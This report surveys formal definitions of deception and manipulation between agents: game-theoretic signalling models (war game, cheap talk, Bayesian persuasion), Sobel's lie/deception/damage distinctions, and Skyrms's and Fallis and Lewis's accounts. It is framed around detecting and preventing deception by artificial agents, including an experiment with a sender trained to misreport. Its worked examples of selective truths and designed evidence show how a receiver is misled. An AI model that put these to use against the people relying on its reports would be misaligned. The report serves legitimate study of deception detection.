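# Formal definitions of manipulation and deception between artificial agents

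## Influence between agents and what a definition must settle

Deception and manipulation are kinds of influence in which one agent's actions lead another to believe or choose something it otherwise would not have. Philosophers have long argued over how to distinguish them from ordinary persuasion. Engineers who want to detect or prevent deception by artificial agents need a definition exact enough for a program to apply, and they can't simply ask these systems about their motives. Researchers have built such definitions mainly from game theory, which studies decisions whose payoffs depend on what others decide, and from causal models, which describe what would have happened if some fact had been different.

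Most influence between agents is harmless, and much of it is the reason for having several agents. For example, a delivery robot can change its partner's route by reporting a closed road, and a buyer can change a seller's next offer by turning down the current one. In this report, the influencer is the agent that exerts the influence, and the target is the agent whose belief or choice it affects. When the influence is a signal, they are usually called the sender and receiver.

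A designer could try to forbid influence altogether. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried this by cutting, during training, the causal route from the sender's action to the target's decision. In one of their two games, the sender sees a random number between 0 and 2 and the target has to bet on it. The sender gets a reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten a particular wrong bet would give it a larger one. With the route cut, the sender could not earn a reward and the target had no information, so every policy did equally well and the agents learned nothing. A second method left the route open but rejected any policy that met a formal definition of deception, and it reached the best payoff that honest reporting allows. These are toy games with the target's policy fixed in advance, and Sahbane and colleagues call them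 simplistic. But a ban on influence would still be a problem in a larger experiment, because it stops agents from teaching, persuading and coordinating as well as from deceiving. How well the second method works depends on its definition of deception.

### Games and causal graphs

An agent here need not have a mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision, or the probabilities of its decisions, for everything it may observe. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and the agent chooses its policy to maximize expected utility.

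A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for any agent, and a game can have more than one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a job market in which a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, university is unpleasant (more so for a lazy worker), and the firm sees whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working. In one equilibrium, neither type of worker goes to university and the firm always hires, which gives the worker a payoff of 5. In another, both types go to university because the firm would too often reject a worker without a degree, and the worker's expected payoff falls to 3.5. A claim about how agents behave "in equilibrium" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which equilibrium.

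The degree in this example is a signal, an action that another agent, the receiver, sees and may learn from. The receiver uses Bayesian updating. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability that the sender would have sent this signal in that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The meaning of a signal therefore depends on how likely each kind of sender is to send it. If both kinds of worker study, a degree carries no information about diligence.

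Hammond and colleagues combine the two bodies of theory in a model they call a structural causal game, a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Its chance variables represent facts about the environment, its decision variables represent the agents' choices, and its utility variables represent their payoffs. Each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. An arrow into a chance or utility variable shows that another variable helps to determine it. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows that the agent sees a variable before deciding, so a missing arrow represents something the agent does not know. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) traces the steps that lead up to such models. An ordinary causal graph does not mark out decisions, an influence diagram adds a single agent's decisions and utilities, and a multi-agent influence diagram also treats the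 adversary as a strategic decision-maker.

"Structural" means that all randomness is in background variables, which together with the policies determine everything else. One can then answer a counterfactual question by working back from what actually happened to the background conditions that could have produced it, changing the variable of interest, and running the game forward again.

In models with several agents, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether the agents know about it, a complication that single-agent models do not have. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the agents have settled on their policies, when none can react, from those made before, when all can. Suppose a lottery decides who goes to university. If a firm knows this, it no longer infers anything about applicants from their degrees, and its best response is to hire everyone. Otherwise,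 it hires as before. Any definition that compares what a target did with what it would have done otherwise must specify which of these two kinds of intervention it uses.

### The war game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees that action, but not the sender's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The sender gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for taking the action it prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one, and otherwise 0.

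| Sender's type and action | Target spares (sender, target) | Target attacks (sender, target) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game's graph has one chance variable, the sender's type. An information link runs from the type to the sender's decision, and another runs from the sender's decision to the target's. No information link runs from the type to the target's decision, so the target does not observe the type directly, and the example depends on this.

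Ward and colleagues adapted the game from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987). According to a blog summary, *Cho and Kreps* (2013), the types in the original are "surly" and "wimp", again at 90 and 10 per cent, and each gets the point for having the breakfast he prefers, which is beer for the surly type and quiche for the wimp.

Now suppose the sender always defends, whatever its type, and the target attacks only after a retreat. A strong sender gets 3, the most the game offers. A weak sender gets 2. If it retreated, it would take its preferred action but be attacked, for a total of 1. So neither type gains by switching. The target always sees a defence, so the updating rule gives the probability of a strong sender as 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9, unchanged from the prior. Sparing is then worth 0.9 and attacking 0.1. The plan to attack after a retreat does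 not lower the target's payoff, because the sender never retreats. Neither player gains by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

That unused plan still affects the sender's choice, because if the target spared everyone, a weak sender would retreat and collect 3. If the target attacks a retreating sender with probability *r*, retreating is worth 1 + 2(1 − *r*) to a weak sender, which is no better than the 2 it gets by defending only if *r* is at least one half. The war game therefore differs from a babbling equilibrium, which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where the sender's strategy does not depend on its type and the receiver's does not depend on the signal. In the war game, the target's strategy depends on the signal even though the sender's does not depend on its type.

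The natural comparison is honest signalling, in which the sender defends when strong and retreats when weak, while the target keeps the same policy. The sender's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 when it always defends. The target gets 1 with honest signals, since it never errs, and 0.9 when the sender always defends. Both differences come from the 10% of cases in which the sender is weak. Honest signalling is not an equilibrium, because a weak sender does better to defend if retreating would bring an attack.

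The bluff also relies on weak senders being rare. If most senders were weak, a target would do better to attack a sender that always defends.

The game has a second equilibrium, in which the sender always retreats and the target attacks only after a defence. A strong sender gets 2, because defending would bring an attack and leave it with 1, and a weak sender gets 3. The sender's expected payoff drops to 2.1, while the target's stays at 0.9. The attack makes sense only if the target takes an unexpected defence as a sign of weakness. But a weak sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 by defending, whereas a strong one might gain. Cho and Kreps proposed restrictions on what receivers may believe after unexpected signals, to eliminate equilibria that seem unintuitive in this way. Ward and colleagues analyse the equilibrium in which the sender always defends.

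### Four elements

Definitions of deception and manipulation use different combinations of four elements: a false belief in the target, a change in the target's choice, an intention in the influencer, and a loss to the target. Each element is hard to define precisely, even in a game with two types and four actions.

A definition that requires a false belief has to specify whether belief is a probability, and if so how high it must be, or something inferred from behaviour. When a weak sender defends, the target assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sender being strong, which is exactly what its evidence supports. Over many rounds it would be right as often as it expects to be, so it is hard to call this a mistake. But in this round the sender is weak, and the target acts just as it would if it were certain that the sender was strong.

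If a definition requires that the target's choice changed, the difficulty is choosing the baseline. If the sender could not signal, the target would rely on its prior and still not attack, so the bluff changes nothing compared with silence, though it prevents an attack compared with honest signalling. A third baseline is the choice the target would have made if it had seen the sender's type, which amounts to adding the missing information link to the graph. This is called a counterfactual observation. The outcome again depends on who knows about the change. If the link is added after the sender has committed to defending, a weak sender defends, is attacked and gets nothing, and the sender's expected payoff is 2.7. If the sender knows about the link beforehand, it retreats when weak, because the target would attack anyway, and its expected payoff is 2.8. The target gets 1 in both cases.

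The loss has the same problem, since it is 0.1 when measured against honest signalling and zero when measured against silence. It is also doubtful whether the definition should include a loss. A supplier that wins a contract with a better offer costs its rival money without wronging it. Deception may also cause no loss. The philosopher Thomas Carson discusses a person who lies about his age to a stranger on a train, and Carson finds it hard to see how this could harm anyone. According to the review of his book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson considers harm when judging whether a deception is wrong, not when deciding whether an act is a deception.

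Intention is harder to detect than the other three. A strong sender prefers to defend anyway, but a weak sender that defends loses a point and gains only the target's holding off. Formal tests of intention check for this kind of pattern, roughly by determining whether the agent would have been as content with another action if the outcome had been certain anyway.

### Carson's definition and the place of intention

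Most work on the subject starts from a definition in Carson's 2010 book, which Cohen (2020) quotes in *Manipulation and Deception*. Under this definition, one person deceives another if and only if the first intentionally causes the second to believe, or continue believing, something false that the first does not believe to be true. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson gives a rougher version that requires only the intention and the false belief. It does not require the deceived person to choose differently or suffer a loss.

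The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) collects several of the cases that the smaller clauses address. In one, Michael has no opinion about the state of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. If he deceives her, then a deceiver need not believe that what he conveys is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. (Carson also offers a stricter variant, in which the deceiver must know or believe that the claim is false.) The clause about persisting in a false belief covers people who would have given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted. The war game needs that clause because the target leans towards believing that the sender is strong from the start, and a weak sender that defends only keeps the target from finding out otherwise.

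Carson's definition does not require anyone to make a statement. A person can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if leaving on holiday, or by making a true remark that invites a false conclusion. This suits artificial agents, whose signals are often just actions. Philosophers disagree more about how the false belief must be caused. Some hold that deception must work through evidence, so implanting a belief by surgery or drugs would not count, while Carson allows for a definition that accepts any kind of cause. This disagreement may matter more for programs than for people, because some programs can write directly into another's memory.

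Manipulation differs from deception in more than severity. Cohen argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception, and that deception is normally morally worse.

The deepest disagreement is over the word "intentionally". An outcome-based definition refers only to effects on the target's beliefs, choices or payoff, while an intention-based definition also requires that the influencer acted in order to bring the effect about. This disagreement predates its use in computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an outcome-based dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", and its main objection is that the definition is too broad. It would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceiving. It would also count Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning David Lewis, and unintentionally leads him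 to expect one on C. S. Lewis. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan accepted that deception can be unintentional. Most others, including Cohen, do not, and many use "mislead" to cover accidental cases as well.

It is unclear how much weight that majority should carry in software design. Philosophers were mostly asking when a person has deceived somebody, with blame in mind, and for that purpose Steffi's slip is clearly different from a con. An engineer who penalises or shuts down agents for deceiving also has reason to separate honest errors from deception, but then needs a test for the reasons behind a system's behaviour. Ward and colleagues, who build such a test, concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. Outcome-based definitions don't need this test. They suit someone who wants to protect the target, which is no better off for having been misled by accident.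 They can also, in principle, cover harm that many agents cause together without any of them aiming at it, whereas under an intention-based definition no agent in such a case has deceived anyone, however large the harm.

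## Sharing, withholding and misreporting information in equilibrium

A weak sender in the war game gives up a point when it signals by defending, but agents can send many messages without giving anything up. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it, true or false, doesn't lower the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. A receiver has no reason to take cheap talk literally, but can still learn from it if the two agents want similar enough things.

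### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can learn. In their model, the sender observes a number and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. The number could be the right amount to spend on a public project, an example from *Signaling Games*. The receiver wants to spend exactly that amount, and the sender wants to spend a bit more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

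The simplest case can be solved by hand. Let the number *t* lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the receiver spends *a*, it loses (*a* − *t*)² and the sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is the sender's bias, here 0.1.

Exact honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the receiver believed every report, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the spending it wants. But the sender can credibly say "low" or "high". The receiver's best response is to spend the midpoint of the interval reported. If the cutoff is *c*, it therefore spends *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, so its favourite amount, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between these two amounts. This gives *c* = 0.3, with spending of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The "high" interval has to be wider, because otherwise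 a sender just below the cutoff would prefer to say "high".

A third message is impossible at this bias. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, so three intervals would add up to more than 1. In general, an equilibrium with *N* intervals exists only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Dean derives the same limit in *Cheap Talk* (2017), with the bias on the receiver's side. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals and a bias of 0.05 allows three, while at 0.25 or more the sender can convey no information.

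| What the sender conveys (bias 0.1) | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact number | 0 | 0.010 |

Before it sees the number, the sender would also prefer to always report it exactly. But exact reporting can't be an equilibrium, because once the sender knows the number it would rather exaggerate, and the receiver knows this.

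The agents may not reach the informative equilibrium, because babbling, where the receiver ignores the messages, is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, even when the agents' interests coincide. The words used as messages are also arbitrary, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work equally well.

Cheap talk conveys no information if every type of sender wants the same thing from the receiver. *Signaling Games* gives the example of workers describing their ability, who would all send whichever message brought the highest wage. The same would happen in the war game if the sender could only announce its strength. Both types want the target to hold off, so both would make whichever announcement achieved that, and the target would learn nothing.

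At the opposite extreme, a sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If all senders want the receiver to think highly of them, the best type proves its quality. The second-best type is then the best of those still silent, so it gains by proving its quality too, and this continues until silence indicates the worst type. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) treats free lying and impossible lying as the ends of a range, with costly lying in between. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) covers the same range using a detector that raises an alarm, with some probability, when a message is false. Its numerical results suggest that a deceptive sender sometimes gains from a more accurate detector.

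### The prosecutor and the judge

A sender may also choose what evidence to gather before anyone knows what it will show. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge places equal value on convicting a guilty defendant and acquitting an innocent one. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

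With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get an incriminating result, so the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to guilt when she sees one. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

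The judge's beliefs are right on average. They are 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the true rate of guilt. The prosecutor can't do better because a conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, and beliefs that average 0.3 can reach 0.5 in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct updating only requires beliefs to average to the prior, and that every spread of beliefs with that average can be produced by some investigation.

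The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She would reach 70 correct verdicts out of 100 by acquitting everyone, and she also reaches 70 with the prosecutor's investigation (the 40 innocent people she acquits and the 30 guilty ones she convicts).

The scheme works only if the prosecutor must report the result honestly. If it could report anything, it would always claim an incriminating result, so the judge would ignore the claim and acquit. Enforcing honest reporting therefore raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%.

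### The receiver that updates correctly

A receiver that knows the sender's policy and updates by Bayes' rule has beliefs that are correct on average, whatever the policy is. If deception means causing false beliefs, it is unclear how the sender could deceive such a receiver.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. If mates and predators flash alike, then once the prey have adapted, a flash doesn't indicate which one sent it, and it isn't obvious that the copied signal still deceives anyone. The essay names Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis among those who accept that it doesn't deceive, in order to keep a tidy formal definition.

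However, beliefs that are right on average across many cases can still be wrong in individual ones. In 100 rounds of the war game where the sender always defends, about 90 senders are strong and 10 are weak, and the target gives a probability of 0.9 to "strong" every time. Its belief is too low by 0.1 in 90 rounds and too high by 0.9 in the other 10. The errors cancel, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9, but this doesn't help the target in the 10 rounds where it spares a weak sender. It knows that such rounds occur but can't tell which they are. The judge likewise knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but not which half.

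An incriminating result for an innocent defendant moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, away from the truth. But a weak sender's defence leaves the target's belief unchanged, so it can mislead only compared with a retreat.

### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, bases his definitions on this comparison with other messages. These definitions apply to one message in one state of the world, so they can classify single cases even when the receiver's beliefs are right on average.

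A lie requires words with an accepted meaning. A message that means "the state is one of these" is a lie if the actual state is not among them, and true if it is. A true message is the whole truth only if it names just the actual state. The receiver's reaction and the speaker's purpose don't matter, so an ironic remark is usually a lie. Defending in the war game can't be a lie because it has no accepted meaning.

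A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's belief closer to the truth. Write μ(· | *m*) for the receiver's belief after message *m*, and let θ be the true state. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, after which the receiver would give θ some probability, such that

μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives θ no probability at all. In other words, the belief after *m* is the belief after *n* diluted with something certainly false. When there are only two states, this means simply that *n* would have given the truth a higher probability.

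A message is damaging if, in the actual state, another message would have led the receiver to choose an action with a higher payoff for the receiver.

In the war game, a weak sender's defence is both deceptive and damaging. It is deceptive because the target gives "weak" a probability of 0.1 after a defence but would give it a higher one after a retreat. Bayes' rule does not fix that second probability, since no sender retreats, but it must be at least 0.5 for an attack to make sense. The defence is damaging because the target gets 0 for sparing the weak sender and would have got 1 if the sender had retreated. A strong sender's defence is neither deceptive nor damaging, because a retreat would have made the target less sure of the truth.

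So deception can occur in equilibrium against a receiver that makes no mistakes. Sobel contrasts this with the view of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who consider beliefs false only if they conflict with the prior and the equilibrium policies. By that definition, there can be no false beliefs in equilibrium.

Sobel's definition has an odd consequence in the game's other equilibrium, where everyone retreats and the target takes a defence as a sign of weakness. A weak sender prefers to retreat there, but its retreat counts as deceptive and damaging because defending would have raised the target's belief that the sender is weak from 0.1 to at least 0.5. This classification depends entirely on how the target would interpret a signal it never sees. Sobel's narrower notion of a bluff avoids this problem. A bluff is a deceptive act that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known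 the state. A weak sender would still retreat if the target knew the sender was weak, so retreating is not a bluff, whereas defending in the first equilibrium is.

The prosecutor's scheme shows another limit of the definition. Suppose an agent knows who is guilty and reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. Each false report is deceptive, because the agent could have cleared that person. Now suppose a prosecutor designs an investigation that produces the same pattern of reports, and must report whatever it finds. The prosecutor has no other message to send, so the definition, strictly applied, doesn't count its reports as deceptive. Yet the judge forms the same beliefs in both cases. The definition covers only the choice of message, and the prosecutor misleads the judge earlier, through the design of the investigation.

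### Why the three come apart

A lie need not deceive, because the receiver may expect it. If every referee exaggerates by the same known amount, a reader can subtract the exaggeration and form accurate beliefs. Sobel also shows that, in cheap talk, swapping the meanings of messages can make the sender's policy include lies without changing how much the receiver learns.

Damage can also occur without deception. In the spending example, a sender that sees 0.35 says "high", and the receiver spends 0.65. If the sender had said "low", the receiver would have spent 0.15, which is closer to 0.35. The same is true for every number between 0.3 and 0.4, so "high" is damaging in a tenth of all cases. But it isn't deceptive, provided the receiver interprets any unused message as one of these two. "Low" would have made the receiver rule out 0.35 altogether, so no available message would have brought its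 belief closer to the truth. The receiver still prefers this equilibrium to babbling. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, instead call a receiver "deceivable" over any interval within which the sender's message doesn't let it tell one value from another, which would cover both "low" and "high".

The clearest example of deception without a lie is a true but selective statement. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be good, worn or broken, and the seller knows which. At the asking price, the buyer gains 4 from a good machine, loses 1 on a worn one and loses 7 on a broken one, so without any information it would not buy. The machine is worn, and the buyer is credulous in Sobel's sense, taking each statement literally and assuming nothing more.

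| Seller's statement about the worn machine | Lie | Deceptive | Damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is worn" | No | No | No |
| "It is not broken" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It is broken" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the item is worn, "It is not broken" is true. But the buyer then considers good and worn equally likely, expects to gain 1.5 by buying, and loses 1 when it buys. The statement is deceptive because the seller could have said "worn". "It is broken" is a lie that also deceives the buyer, but the buyer loses nothing because it would decline a worn item anyway.

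Whether the selective statement counts as deceptive depends on the baseline. Compared with silence, it raises the buyer's probability for the truth from one third to one half. Sobel considers a rival definition that uses the prior as its benchmark, under which this kind of partial disclosure is not deceptive. He rejects it partly because it could classify a message as deceptive even if the message had no influence on the receiver. In this example, the buyer's belief also improves by the rival definition's standard, yet the buyer loses money that silence would have saved.

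Whether the seller's true statement deceives also depends on the buyer. A buyer that knows the seller can prove the machine's condition would expect the seller of a good machine to say so. It would infer from "not broken" that this machine is worn, and so would not be deceived. Selective disclosure can persist against a rational buyer if the buyer isn't sure the seller knows the machine's condition, because the seller may have said little out of ignorance.

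### When deception must do damage

Whether deception must harm the receiver depends on the receiver's preferences. Sobel first considers receivers for whom exactly one action in each state has a positive payoff and all others have a payoff of zero. A deceptive message never leaves such a receiver better off than the more accurate message it replaced, provided ties are resolved in the receiver's favour. The target in the war game is a receiver of this kind.

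For other receivers, a stronger condition is necessary. A message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have moved the receiver's belief in a straight line towards certainty of the truth. Such a move adds weight to the true state and keeps the relative weights of the false states the same, so if the receiver's best action changes, it becomes better suited to the truth. A strongly deceptive message therefore does damage, whatever the receiver's preferences, as long as it leads to an action that would no longer be a best response after the other message. "It is broken" doesn't meet this condition. With two states, all deceptive messages are strongly deceptive. With more, a message that is deceptive but not strongly deceptive can also change the relative weights of the false states, and the receiver may act better as a result. If the two agents have identical payoffs, no equilibrium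 message is damaging.

The abstract of a later talk by Sobel, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (UC Irvine, 2024), describes a family of definitions of deception. Under each, behaviour is deceptive if and only if it harms a player whose preferences belong to a corresponding class. Regulators have tended to include harm in the definition itself. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines require a deceptive practice to have a material effect on the consumer, which Sobel considers closer to his notion of damage than to his notion of deception. Later definitions for artificial agents address gains and losses directly.

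Sobel informally describes deception as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, but his formal definition is based on outcomes and does not include purpose. The beliefs it considers are those the sender expects to produce.

### Receivers with a wrong model of the sender

The guarantee that the receiver's beliefs are correct on average assumes that she knows the sender's policy. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation never incriminates an innocent person. She is then certain of guilt in 60% of cases, so her average belief in guilt is 0.6, twice the true rate. The 60% limit on convictions also no longer holds, because the prosecutor can switch to an investigation that incriminates everybody. As long as the judge keeps her mistaken belief, she will convict all 100 defendants.

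In the war game, the same kind of mistake lets a bluff succeed even when most senders are weak. If 60% of senders are weak and every sender defends, a target that believes only strong senders defend will spare them all and be right 40% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it ignored the signal and always attacked.

Deception can occur even when only some receivers are naive. Sobel discusses a model by Vincent Crawford in which a player announces its next move in a game of pure conflict. If all players are fully rational, the announcement conveys no information and deceives nobody. If some players take announcements literally and some always tell the truth, a sophisticated player can profit by lying to the literal ones.

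A receiver can make a much subtler error than credulity by applying accurate overall statistics about its opponent to a single round. In a model by Ettinger and Jehiel, two players play a game of pure conflict twice. The first player is equally likely to be rational or a simple type that always plays "up". The rational one plays "up" in the first round and "down" in the second. The second player knows that a rational opponent plays "up" half the time overall, but it doesn't distinguish between rounds. After seeing "up", it gives the simple type a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, although the correct figure is 1/2. This error changes its reply and, with Ettinger and Jehiel's payoffs, raises its expected loss in the second round from 2.5 to 5.

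A receiver may also credit the sender with too much knowledge. Kristóf Madarász studies receivers who can pay to check a report and who overestimate the chance that the sender knows their cost of checking. If checking is fairly cheap, such a receiver checks too little, because it assumes that the sender knows checking is cheap and won't risk a lie.

When the two agents disagree about the facts of the game, Sobel applies his definitions from the sender's point of view, so what the sender attempts can differ from what results. For example, the sender may expect the buyer to take "not broken" literally when the buyer sees through it, or expect the receiver to discount an exaggeration that the receiver fully believes.

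## Deception defined by its effects

Females of one kind of firefly lure and eat the males of another species by copying its mating flashes. They presumably intend nothing by this, so Carson's definition, which requires an intention, leaves out one of the best-known examples of deception in nature. Biologists and philosophers who wanted to include such cases defined deception by its effects alone. Researchers on artificial agents borrowed this approach because it doesn't require them to establish what a program intends.

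Measuring an effect requires a baseline. The baseline can be what the receiver believed before the signal, what it would do if it saw the truth, or what payoff it would have got without the sender. Researchers have tried all three, and the resulting definitions give different results even in simple cases.

### Skyrms's signalling account

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed the best-known definition of this kind in his book *Signals* (2010). He built on David Lewis's sender-receiver model, which assumed rational agents with thoughts. Skyrms showed that natural selection can also produce signalling systems in creatures much simpler than people, as Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. The probabilities in Skyrms's definition are therefore how likely each state is, given the signal and the sender's policy, and need not be anyone's beliefs.

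Skyrms measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *s* as

log₂ Pr(*s* | *m*) − log₂ Pr(*s*),

which is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. It is deceptive if the sender sends such misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each agent's payoff with what it would have got if the receiver had known the actual state for certain, as Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out.

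They also illustrate Skyrms's main example with a story about a species in which equal numbers of females are terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. A female signals her type, and a male then chooses where to mate.

| Female's type | Dry land (female, male) | Water (female, male) | Beach (female, male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

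Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, the male considers terrestrial and amphibious females equally likely, so the beach is worth 8 to him and the other places 5 each, and he chooses the beach. After the other signal, he chooses the water. Neither side gains by changing its policy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the signal misinformation. Her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and his is 8 instead of 10. The signal is therefore deceptive, as it is when a terrestrial female sends it. Skyrms modified the game so that every signal works like this, and concluded that universal deception can be an equilibrium, whereas Kant had argued that it would defeat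 itself.

Yet the male benefits from these signals. He averages 8.7 with them, whereas without them his best choice would be the water, which is worth 6.7 on average.

### What counts as misleading

Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms is right that deception is misleading someone to one's own benefit, but wrong about what misleading is. Their counterexample is a ball hidden under one of three cups. Someone lifts the third cup and finds nothing, which only rules out a wrong answer. The probabilities change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Because the probability has risen for the other empty cup, what the person saw is misinformation by Skyrms's test. The amphibious female's signal changes the male's probabilities in exactly the same way.

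The test can also classify both a change and its reversal as misleading. If the first state is the actual one, a move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability of the second state, which is false. The move back raises the probability of the third, which is also false.

Fallis and Lewis propose asking instead whether the signal made the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but on every measure they have proposed, ruling out a false state improves it. A defender of Skyrms could adopt this repair without changing much. Skyrms already uses a measure of distance between probability distributions that, applied here, would make a signal misleading exactly when it lowers the probability of the actual state. But the defender would lose Skyrms's answer to Kant. Fallis (2015) argues in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal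 Deception* that the signals in Skyrms's example merely leave the receiver less well informed than it could have been.

But the repaired definition excludes what many people would call a standard case of deceiving someone with the truth. The seller's true statement that a worn machine is "not broken" changes the credulous buyer's probabilities just as the empty cup does, so it doesn't mislead according to the accuracy test.

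Fallis and Lewis accepted the same result for the fireflies, because the flash no longer misleads males that have adapted to it. Some researchers avoid this conclusion by counting it as deception when a sender merely prevents the receiver from becoming better informed. Fallis and Lewis object that this is keeping the receiver in the dark, not deceiving it. They later changed their minds about mimicry, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they offer a new account of what a signal means, under which the mimic does mislead its victim.

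### Who benefits, and compared with what

The benefit condition replaces intention. If a sender gains from misleading a receiver, the gain sustains the behaviour, so the behaviour is not accidental. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's version of the condition cannot replace intention in this way, because it compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would get if the receiver knew everything, and that comparison may be unrelated to the sender's actual options.

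In one game, a female can send three signals. If she is amphibious, the first misleads the male and gives her a payoff of 4, the second reveals her type and gives her 0, and the third conveys no information and gives her 12. Skyrms's test classifies the first signal as deceptive because misleading the male gives her a higher payoff than revealing her type. But she would do much better by sending the third signal, which misleads nobody, so sending the first looks like a mistake that selection would remove.

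The same comparison can also miss deception. In another game, both animals would get a payoff of 10 if the amphibious female could reveal her type, but neither of her two signals does this. If she falsely signals that she is terrestrial, she gets 5 and the male gets 0. If she sends the other signal, each gets 2. Selection therefore makes the false signal more common. Under Skyrms's test, this is not deception, because 5 is less than the 10 she would get from a male that knew her type. An artificial agent with a restricted set of messages could be in the same position.

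Fallis and Lewis would also drop the requirement that deception leave the receiver worse off. It excludes well-meant lies, and the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. Skyrms himself did not think the requirement mattered much.

Their own positive example is not entirely convincing. They suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females each send their own signal 7/9 of the time and the other's signal 2/9 of the time. An amphibious female that sends the "terrestrial" signal then lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9, under a policy that earns her the maximum of 10. However, the misleading signal makes no difference to anyone's payoff, because the male goes to the beach after either signal. If she did not mislead him, she would still get 10 and he would still get 8.

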